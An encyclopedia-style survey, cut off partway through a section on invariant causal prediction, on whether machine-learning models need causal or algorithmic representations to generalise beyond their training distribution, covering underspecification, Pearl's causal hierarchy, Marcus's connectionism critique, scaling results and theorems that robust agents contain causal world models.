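# Whether out-of-distribution generalisation requires causal or algorithmic representations

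## What out-of-distribution generalisation is and what is said to be required for it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a learned model to perform well on inputs or tasks from a source that differs from the source of its training examples. Machine learning researchers describe the training source as a probability distribution, the *training distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible example. Developers usually test a model by counting its errors on examples from this distribution that they held back from training. In the harder case of OOD generalisation, the test examples come from a different source, such as images from a hospital's new camera or sums longer than any in the training set. The difference between the training source and the test source is called a *distribution shift*.

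Many researchers hold that a model can work reliably after a shift only if it represents the causes behind its data, or the procedure that yields the right answers. They often add that *pretraining*, in which a large model is trained on broad data, usually by predicting missing or next pieces, does not produce such representations. Others expect broad data and scale to be enough. Much of the dispute goes back to arguments in the 1980s about whether the human mind could be a neural network.

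### Why training data leave the rest open

Training adjusts a model until its *loss*, a number that measures its errors, is low on the training examples. Inputs that the training source never produces do not affect the loss. Two models can therefore have the same loss on both training and held-back examples, yet give completely different answers on inputs from outside that source. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, since the training objective is an average over one source and OOD performance is an average over another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, and one of their simplest demonstrations uses an epidemic.

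They simulated a disease with the standard equations of epidemiology, in which the course of an outbreak depends on a transmission rate β and on the number of days D that a patient stays infectious. In the early weeks, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, as does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. The curves coincide at first, but the ten-day disease peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once and the two-day disease with under 5 percent. The forecast failed even though it used the causal equations that had generated the data, because the early data did not determine β and D separately. To narrow down these values, working epidemiologists use outside knowledge, for instance about how long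 patients stay infectious and how many people they meet.

The same ambiguity arises in large networks even when no one designs the training to produce it. D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not usefully predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

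A model can also fail because it relies on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so after a shift. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. Because the ink reflects the doctor's judgement, the best possible model by the training standard uses it, and training on more photographs from the same clinics would only reinforce this reliance. Underspecification is milder because a sound model is among those that do equally well by the training standard, though training may not find it.

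### A barometer and an addition table

Suppose that air pressure is low on one day in five. A storm follows on 90 percent of the low-pressure days and on 5 percent of the others, and a barometer shows the pressure without error. In a log of readings and storms, P(storm | low reading) = 0.9, where the bar means "given that". A model trained on the log will forecast well for years. Then somebody sets the needle to "low" by hand on days chosen by coin toss. The model still forecasts a 0.9 chance of a storm on those days, but the actual chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, the base rate for all days.

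The barometer is a stock example in the philosophy of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an experimenter testing whether the needle causes storms must set it independently of the pressure. If the experimenter watched the weather and set the needle to match, the correlation would remain even though the needle causes nothing. An *intervention* is therefore an outside change that sets or alters a variable and affects other variables only through that one. The computer scientist Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes it as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. In this notation, P(storm | do(reading = low)) is 0.22.

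A *causal model* describes which variables affect which, precisely enough to predict the result of any intervention on them. One can draw it as a graph, here with one arrow from pressure to the barometer reading and another from pressure to storm. Each variable has a mechanism, which is an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. To predict the result of an intervention, one replaces the equation of the variable being changed with a fixed value, leaves the other equations alone, and recomputes. The storm equation includes pressure but not the reading, so moving the barometer's needle does not affect the weather.

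We could not have inferred this graph from the log alone, because a graph in which needles cause storms would produce the same entries. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Observations of the two quantities cannot distinguish between these explanations without further assumptions.

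Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining, and the barometer example gives a different probability at each. At the level of seeing, the probability of a storm when the needle stands at low is 0.9. At the level of doing, the probability of a storm if I push the needle to low is 0.22. Imagining covers questions about what would have happened otherwise. If the needle stood at low yesterday and a storm came, the probability that the storm would still have come had I pushed the needle to high is 1, because the storm did happen and the needle does not appear in its equation. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The scheme is still standard; *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses it and places ordinary supervised learning at the level of seeing.

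Addition raises a similar difficulty, although it involves no causes. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries but none for 100 + 1. The rule that children learn needs only the hundred sums of single digits and an instruction for carrying: add the rightmost column, write down the last digit, carry the rest to the next column, and repeat. It works for 100 + 1 and every other pair of whole numbers. This rule is an *algorithmic representation*, meaning a procedure in code, text or a network's weights that computes the right answer on every allowed input, not only on those near the training examples. However, the rule "add, but answer 0 if either number exceeds 99" also agrees with all 10,000 entries, so the table alone does not determine which rule is correct.

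Errors on very long inputs are weak evidence that a system lacks a rule, unless the tester has ruled out a shortage of working space. A person who loses track of a long sum but gets it right with pencil and paper already knew how to add. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, use such cases to separate what a system knows from the memory and time it has.

### Kinds of shift

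"Out of distribution" covers changes that make very different demands on a model.

| Kind of shift | What differs at test time | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed input frequencies | Familiar inputs in other proportions | Weather stations at other altitudes |
| Broken correlations | A cue no longer goes with the answer | Skin photographs without surgical ink |
| Values outside the range | Quantities larger or smaller than any in training | An epidemic past its early weeks |
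| Longer inputs | More symbols or steps than in any training example | Ten-digit sums after two-digit ones |
| New combinations | Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement | "The girl loves John" after "John loves the girl" |
| New rules | The task itself | A game whose rules the player must work out |

A change in how often different cases occur is sometimes harmless, depending on the direction of the prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the physics that makes high places cold is nearly the same, so a model trained in one country to predict temperature from altitude should work in the other. A model that predicts altitude from temperature should not, because its best guess depends on how many stations are at high altitude.

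The causal argument is strongest when frequencies change or correlations break. It is weaker when values fall outside the training range, because a mechanism may take a form there that the training data never showed. The algorithmic argument is strongest for longer inputs and new combinations. When the rules are new, neither an old causal model nor an old algorithm is enough, and the system has to find another.

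### The causal argument

In Pearl's account, a change of environment is a change in some of the mechanisms that produce the data. A correlation mixes the effects of several mechanisms, so a model of correlations alone cannot show which mechanism has changed or what is still usable. He concludes that robustness requires a causal model of the environment, and that questions about interventions cannot be answered from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data".

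Schölkopf and colleagues explain why a causal model should survive the change. Take the probability of everything in the barometer log and split it along the arrows:

P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

The hand on the needle replaces P(reading | pressure), and the factors for pressure and storm stand. Now split the same probability against the arrows:

P(reading) × P(storm | reading) × P(pressure | reading, storm)

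In a non-causal representation, a single intervention can change every factor. "Toward Causal Representation Learning" proposes the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the world usually affect only a few causal factors. A learner that stored its knowledge by causal factor would have to relearn only the affected ones, and would need few examples to do so.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the argument as a theorem that, without causal assumptions, no algorithm can generalise uniformly over all possible variations of the environment. It likens this to the No Free Lunch theorem, the classic result that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem concerns all possible variations, but a deployed model encounters only some of them, and a correlation may hold through every one it encounters.

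The premise about passive data is also less secure than it looks. Suppose the needle sometimes sticks at low while the pressure is high, and the log records both. Storms follow on 5 percent of those days. If pressure is the only thing that affects both reading and storm, Pearl's own formula gives the effect of moving the needle:

P(storm | do(reading)) = Σ P(storm | reading, pressure) × P(pressure)

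Summing over the values of pressure gives 0.22, without anyone having touched the needle. The result depends partly on the assumption about pressure, as Pearl would insist, but the log also helped because it contained days on which the cue and the cause did not match. Schölkopf and colleagues allow for an intermediate kind of data, collected passively but across settings where unknown interventions had taken place. Text from the web is plausibly of this kind, and it includes reports of experiments.

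Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer a question such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Any current chatbot will answer it, but researchers still dispute whether the answer comes from something like a causal model or from what people have already written about smoking bans.

### The algorithmic argument

This argument was first made about people. Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked *connectionism*, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units instead of symbols and rules. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. They called this property of thought systematicity, and argued that the only good explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that rules combine. They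 accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, but objected to networks meant to do without one. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists were already trying to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, moved the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn. People who see 2 → 2, 4 → 4, 6 → 6 and 8 → 8 expect 7 → 7, although the examples also fit the rule "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd ones". Marcus trained a small network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. After training on all 1,024 numbers, it copied them correctly. After training on only the even numbers, which end in 0, it copied the other digits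 of an odd number but put a 0 in the last place, in effect subtracting one.

The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. For a connection into an output unit, the adjustment is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from and to the error of the unit it leads to:

weight change = learning rate × error at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

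The last input unit was always at 0, so its outgoing weights never changed. The last output unit never had a target of 1, and nothing the other nine had learned about copying transferred to it. Marcus also trained the network to copy all the numbers first and then to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers as examples, but it still could not reverse the odd ones. A rule with a *variable*, "for any x, output x", applies to every item because it does not refer to particular ones.

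Marcus's proof concerns networks that train each connection independently. Some weights would let these networks copy, but the networks could not learn those weights from the training examples. Experiments are needed to show how far the result extends to later architectures, which apply the same weights at every position in a text.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills quickly with little experience or prior knowledge, as paraphrased in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022). Under this definition, an intelligent system must generalise to new tasks as well as new items.

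### The case for broad data and scale

Those who hold the opposing view argue that if a model has trained on blurred photographs, on lesions with and without ink, and on sums of every length that people write down, then most of its users' inputs lie inside its training distribution. They add that even when an input is new, training may have produced the necessary structure without anyone building it in, since a compact rule is often the easiest way to fit many examples.

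Results from image classifiers partly support this. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that was first trained on about 300 million images. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 86.2 percent, about ten points higher than the smaller network's. Its gains were larger under shift. It scored 55.5 percent against 19.7 on pixelated photographs, and 52.0 against 25.9 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. The ambiguity remained, though. Thirty copies of the larger network that differed only in their final stage of training still varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones, and on low-contrast images they varied more than copies of the smaller network did. Because data and model size increased together, the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

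Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a small, clear example of structure that arises unaided. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which have equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first. They then gave it openings such as abaa, which break the ordering rule and so never occur in training, and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's. The loss does not depend on how the network completes these openings, and two further networks, one given helpful extra data and the other misleading extra data, reached the same test loss but performed very differently. The plain transformer balanced the counts in 43.7 percent of cases, against none before training. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to *inductive biases*, the tendency of an architecture and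 training method to favour some solutions over others. The rate is too low to be reliable generalisation, but the training objective did not reward balancing the counts in these cases at all.

### Information, mechanism and training

People who say that OOD generalisation requires causal or algorithmic representations may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

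The *information claim* is that any system that generalises widely enough must carry the same information as a causal model or algorithm, in whatever form. A huge table listing the chance of a storm under every possible intervention would satisfy it. The natural way to support this claim is to prove it, and there is a proof that causal models are necessary for one class of decision-makers. A counterexample would be a system that kept working under a wide range of shifts although nobody could, even in principle, work out from its behaviour what an intervention would do.

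According to the *mechanism claim*, such a system must compute with an identifiable causal or algorithmic structure, in its weights or in what it writes while working. The gigantic table does not. Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a system meets this requirement. Marcus trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, then gave it "John blickets", with a verb it had not been trained on. It predicted Mary and Susan about equally, as a person might. Yet further training on "John blickets Susan" made it expect Mary less and less, which is not how someone with a concept of a noun would respond. Marcus therefore asks for a systematic mapping between network and algorithm that covers their internal states as well as their predictions. Researchers can look for one by finding a part of the network that seems to hold a variable, changing it, and checking whether the output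 changes as it would in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise when algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers. It also cautions that a variable located on a narrow set of inputs may not be there on others. Evidence against the mechanism claim is harder to get, because nobody can list and exclude every possible mapping.

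The *training claim* is that pretraining does not produce such structure, so it must come from the architecture, the training objective or an outside symbolic system. A single well-examined case of ordinary training that yields both the structure and the generalisation would refute the claim in its general form. Failures that persist as data and models grow, but disappear once someone supplies the structure by other means, would support it. Both kinds of evidence depend on knowing what the training data contained, since a model that was trained on the test items may only be recalling them. Evidence from failures also becomes outdated quickly, because it often comes from models much smaller than current ones, such as the thirty-unit network that could not copy odd numbers.

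## The theorem that robust agents must have learned a causal model

Pearl and Schölkopf and colleagues explain why a causal model should help after a distribution shift. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, for one class of decision problems, agents that handle such shifts well must have learned one. If an agent chooses well under a wide enough range of interventions, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of its environment. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

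Two older results come close to establishing the theorem. The causal hierarchy theorem states that observations almost never determine the effects of all interventions, but an agent might need only a few of those effects to decide well. Transportability theory gives conditions under which knowledge from one setting carries over to another, but only for reasoners whose assumptions all take the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that applying this theory to neural networks, which have many other inductive biases, would assume the conclusion.

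### Decisions, shifts and regret

The theorem uses three kinds of variable. *Chance variables* make up the environment. For a storm forecaster, they are the air pressure, the barometer reading and the storm. The agent sees some of them (here the reading) and sets the *decision variable*, its forecast. The *utility variable* is the reward, which might be 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning what it sees into a decision. The agent's *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy in the same environment. If the best forecaster would be right on 90 percent of days and the agent is right on 85 percent, the regret is 0.05.

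The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Such a rule might fix the variable at a constant, add 3 to it, or swap 0 and 1. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Adding random noise to a variable is an example. Richens and Everitt exclude interventions such as "make Y depend on X" because these presuppose part of the graph. If Y already causes X, the new dependence would create a loop. The permitted shifts include hiding some of the agent's inputs, but not adding new variables, changing the reward or biasing which cases get recorded.

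The theorem also requires two assumptions about the task. First, the decision must not affect any chance variable that affects the reward. Weather forecasting satisfies this because a forecast does not change the weather. Most classification tasks also satisfy it, but driving a car does not. Second, the best policy must depend on how probable the different states of the environment are. Otherwise, one fixed policy would be best everywhere, and the agent would not need to know anything about the environment.

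### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns a perfect agent, which has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments that satisfy the two assumptions, these policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the reward, directly or through other variables. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as X changing only the spread of Y while the expected reward depends only on Y's average. If the environment's probabilities were drawn at random, the chance of such a coincidence would be zero.

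Theorem 2 allows regret of up to δ under each shift, and the policies then determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the worst-case error in the model's probabilities is proportional to δ. The reconstructed graph may omit weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can compute the best policy for any shift and any reward that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. Together, the theorems show that a causal model is necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

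### Reading a cause off an agent's guesses

An example shows how an agent's choices can reveal causal relationships. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. The agent must guess Y without seeing either variable, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. Suppose P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.6. An experimenter does not know these probabilities but can intervene on X and Y and record the agent's guesses.

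The experimenter announces a mixture: with probability q, X will be set to 1, and otherwise Y will be set to 0. Under this mixture,

P(Y = 1) = q × 0.8

An optimal agent guesses 1 once 0.8q exceeds 0.5, which happens at q = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The experimenter raises q from 0 to 1, notes the value at which the guess flips, and divides 0.5 by it to get 0.8. Under do(X = 0) instead of do(X = 1), the guess flips at 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.833. Because the two values differ, setting X must change the chance of Y, so X causes Y.

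If Y caused X instead, setting X would not change Y, so the two flip points would be the same. With Y equal to 1 in 70 percent of cases, both would be at 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714.

The experimenter can also work out from the agent's guesses how often X equals 1. This time the experimenter leaves everything alone with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0. If the agent's guess switches at q = 0.714, then Y is normally 1 with probability 0.7. That is halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, so X must equal 1 half the time. The agent never saw X and was not rewarded for knowing about it. In larger graphs, the argument works backwards from the reward to its direct causes and then to their causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains this intuition in detail.

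Regret makes the flip points less precise. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 might flip anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69 in the do(X = 1) test, so the experimenter's estimate of the 0.8 could fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. In the do(X = 0) test, the agent might flip anywhere between 0.75 and 0.92. If the regret can reach 0.2, the ranges become 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.67 to 1. An agent could then flip at 0.7 in both tests, and the experimenter could not detect the arrow from X to Y from its guesses.

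Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They chose the causal direction, the probabilities and the rewards at random. Their simulated agent picked at random when both decisions satisfied the regret bound, and otherwise took the better one. With the bound at 30 percent of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right graph in about 90 percent of environments, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The simulation calculated each policy from the environment itself, so the experiment tested the procedure but not whether it works on trained networks.

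### Information without a mechanism

These theorems support the information claim. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that any causal question that can be answered from the model can also be answered from the policy. A table of the best guess for every mixture would also be equivalent in this sense, so the theorems neither support nor undermine the mechanism claim. Evidence for that claim has to come from inside a system, as when researchers edited the internal record of a game board in Othello-GPT, a transformer. To extract the causal information from a policy, the experimenter must already know the reward function and which variables exist.

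The result depends heavily on the range of shifts. Suppose the experimenter in the example could intervene only on X. The probability that Y equals 1 would then stay between 0.6 and 0.8, so an agent that always guessed 1 would have no regret under any of these shifts, but its behaviour would not show whether X causes Y. X matters to the decision only because some mixtures also set Y to 0. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still carry part of the causal model, but they do not prove which part, and it may be small for a system that meets only a few kinds of shift.

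The theorems also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows what has changed but cannot relearn medicine there by trial and error. This assumption does not weaken the result. An agent that copes without knowing the shift would also cope if told, since it could ignore what it was told, so it too must have the causal information. The theorems do not address how an agent detects a shift.

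### What observations alone can teach

If robust decisions require causal information, an agent needs a source for it, and its training data may not be enough. Suppose the data are a very long log of X and Y from the example. X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 in 80 percent of the cases where X is 1 and in 60 percent of the rest. This log fits "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well.

Now suppose the test is the mixture that sets X to 1 with probability 0.67 and otherwise sets Y to 0. If X causes Y, then Y equals 1 with probability 0.54 and the agent should guess 1. If Y causes X, that probability is 0.47 and the agent should guess 0. The agent cannot tell from the log which guess is right, however long the log is. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to shifts in both inputs and labels involves a hidden causal discovery problem, in which the learner has to find the direction of causation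 even if that is not its stated task.

An experiment on X would settle how X and Y are causally related. An extra assumption about the form of the mechanisms might also settle it, if the assumption is true. Unlabelled data from a shifted environment can also be enough. For example, if an intervention on Y changes how often X equals 1, then Y causes X.

This result only partly supports the training claim. A model trained on a single unchanging source is not guaranteed to adapt, however much data it sees from that source. But a network designed around causal graphs would have the same problem, because those data do not determine the direction of causation. The obstacle comes from the data together with the learner's assumptions, so it does not count against pretraining on data that include experiments and changes of setting. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods extract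 enough from such data.

### Agents that act and pursue goals

The original theorems assumed that an agent's decisions do not affect the environment that determines its reward. Most agents' decisions do, so the theorems left out most of robotics and control. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) dropped this assumption and extended the result to such agents in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of an autonomous car, whose route affects which lanes are free and how other people drive.

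Richens and other colleagues then studied new goals rather than changed environments. The idea that control requires a model goes back to the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Their paper's title says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but they proved something weaker. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem amounts to saying that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Such a policy could assign the same action to every state, and it would be odd to call that a model.

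The 2025 theorem replaces this with a measurable condition. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees which one it is in. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed transition probability P, and a *world model* here is an estimate of all these probabilities. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and n is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines every transition probability with an error of at most

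√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.067 with a failure rate of 5 percent and at most 0.092 with a failure rate of 50 percent. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must contain quite accurate information about its environment.

The proof again relies on flip points. The agent's goal is to try action a in state s a hundred times and arrive at s′ either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. If the probability P that a leads from s to s′ is 0.3, an optimal agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30. We can therefore estimate P by giving the agent this goal for every value of k and noting where it switches.

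The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose every goal is to reach some state on the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. Its choices are consistent with an environment in which all actions are equally likely to succeed, whether that likelihood is high or low, so they put no limits on any single transition probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a partial world model from such an agent's policy. Many prediction tasks reward only the next step, so the theorem does not guarantee that a system that performs well on them has learned a world model.

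They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them more competent. All of them failed completely at some goals, which makes the worst-case bound useless. Yet the average error of the extracted world model was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. The theorem's conclusion thus seems to extend to some agents that break its assumptions, at least in small environments.

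A world model in this sense contains less information than a causal model. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, with X affecting Y within the same time step. An agent needs only the transition probabilities to plan for any goal, and these are compatible with either direction of causation. But the direction matters if someone intervenes on X. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

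Transition probabilities must meet a further condition to count as causal. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, point out that a prediction conditioned on an action gives the effect of that action only if the actions were random, or if the recorded state includes everything that influences both action and outcome. A log of human driving may not meet this condition, because drivers brake when they see dangers that the log omits, so braking can appear to cause accidents.

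### Chance, memory and uneven ability

In 2026 several groups relaxed the remaining assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem on general agents to those that randomise their actions and see only part of the environment's state. An agent that randomises its actions must still contain a world model if its failure rate is below one half, although the estimate of that model extracted from the agent is less accurate.

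*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average across a set of tests. The tests are bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. A single even bet reveals only whether the event's probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, one offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance until the agent switches.

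Nayebi also places the result on Pearl's three levels. In a fully observed environment, low regret yields the information needed to answer questions about doing, but in general not questions about imagining. If each of two treatments cures half the patients, for example, we can't tell from these rates whether both would cure the same half. An agent also doesn't have to represent distinctions that earn it no reward in the tests. The structure it must have depends on what it has to be good at, so the information claim is a matter of degree.

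Agents that do not know which environment they are in need memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider two environments that lead an agent to the same state but require different actions there. An agent that does well in both must reach that state with different memories, because otherwise it would act the same way in each. A single bit of memory could be enough to distinguish the two environments. Recovering how the environment responds to actions requires memory that is also sufficient to predict the value of actions for a rich set of further goals.

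Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the 2025 theorem's premise. They prove that if a deterministic policy looks only at the current state and is not optimal, then it falls below any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently deep goal. A low failure rate on all goals, however long, is therefore out of reach for such an agent. Lu and colleagues instead assess one transition at a time, using only goals whose success depends on that transition. Where the failure rate on these goals is below one half, the error is at most

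1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the earlier values of P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.017, about a quarter of the 2025 bound. However, the certifying algorithm takes the true probability as an input. So an auditor who knows part of an environment can use the algorithm to check whether the agent knows that part too, but not to discover how an unfamiliar environment works.

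### When causal structure helps a trained model

These proofs don't show whether a developer should build causal structure into a network. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this with *forward models*, networks that predict an action's effects. The experiments used seven artificial environments with 10 or 20 variables and known causal graphs. In the training data, an outside intervention set one randomly chosen variable on about half of the steps. A planner then used each forward model to simulate six possible actions three steps ahead, and rejected any action predicted to push a certain variable past a safety limit.

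The structured model had a separate small network for each variable and learned which other variables to connect to each one. Madapathi compared it with three general-purpose networks, including a small transformer, and scored safety violations on a scale where 0 is the score of a planner that uses the true equations and 1 is the score of a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

| Test | Structured model | Best unstructured model |
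| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the top row is within the noise, but it is clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. If the causal argument is right, the structured model should do better on these actions, because a model with one mechanism per variable can combine mechanisms it learned separately. The structured model also found the exact graph in every 10-variable environment and had a lower prediction error than the other models in all 396 paired comparisons.

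The unstructured networks nevertheless learned much about the effects of actions from the same data. Madapathi explains that if the model receives the full state and nothing hidden influences both action and outcome, ordinary prediction already gives the effect of an intervention. Part of the networks' remaining deficit came from how they handled actions. It shrank when the planner set the chosen variables to their new values and the networks predicted only what followed. In these environments, structure improved accuracy and recombination but was not necessary for learning what actions do.

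The benefit depended on giving the structured model the right variables. When it had to learn its own internal variables from the observations, it was the worst planner of all, with scores of 0.68 for 10 variables and 0.90 for 20. Nothing in training made its third internal variable correspond to the third real one, so intervening on one did not have the intended effect on the other. Even the successful version had the advantage of small environments whose mechanisms had the same general form as its own.

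Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that causal structure made the planner 36 times safer than a transformer. The original model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. The task had tested only whether a model knew that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, and the unsafe values were outside the training range. When Madapathi moved them inside the range, the transformer's violations fell from 15.6 percent to 2.0 percent, so the violations had mostly come from a failure to extrapolate rather than a lack of causal understanding.

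*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) supports the same conclusion for models trained on the behaviour of several interacting agents. Models with and without the causal graph had the same OOD error when they were trained on matched data and had access to the whole state. The graph helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout of the environment changed. Learning robust causal variables from raw, correlated sensor readings was intractable in practice with a limited number of interventions.

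## Predicting from causal features: coloured digits, image domains and sixteen tabular tasks

Causal structure helped the planners in Madapathi's experiments only when someone gave them the right variables. Most developers have only a table of measurements or a folder of photographs, collected in a few places, and want a model that also works elsewhere. One approach from causal theory is to find the causes of the quantity to be predicted and predict from those alone. This has worked on data that researchers constructed to require it. On most of the real datasets tried so far, it has not beaten ordinary models that use every feature, and much of the dispute is now about whether those datasets contain the shifts it was designed to handle.

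### Why the causes should be enough

Suppose clinics want to estimate how severe a patient's infection is. They know the dose of virus the patient received, which is a cause of severity, and the reading of a blood test, which is an effect. An example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, fits this story if we measure each quantity from its average:

dose = noise with variance σ²

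severity = dose + noise with variance σ²

reading = severity + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in one clinic and 20 in another. The best linear prediction from the dose alone has a coefficient of 1 in both clinics. If the prediction also uses the reading, the reading's coefficient is 0.91 in the first clinic and 0.95 in the second, and the dose's coefficient also differs between them. Researchers call a source of data, such as a clinic, an *environment* or *domain*, and they call a relationship *invariant* if it is the same in every environment.

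If a laboratory replaces the blood test, the equation for severity does not change, so predicting severity from the dose works as well as before. A prediction that uses the test reading can be wrong by any amount, because the new readings may be arbitrarily far from the old ones. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, assumed that the target has the same distribution in every task once a certain subset of features is known. They proved that predicting from this subset is then optimal if an adversary chooses the test task. This guarantee is about the worst case, and a real change of clinic may be far milder.

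### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed that if predictions from causes are stable, stability can serve as a test for causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, fits a regression on every subset of the features and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all environments. It reports only the features that all the passing subsets share. The true set of causes should pass unless the test rejects it by chance, so any feature common to all passing subsets must be a cause.

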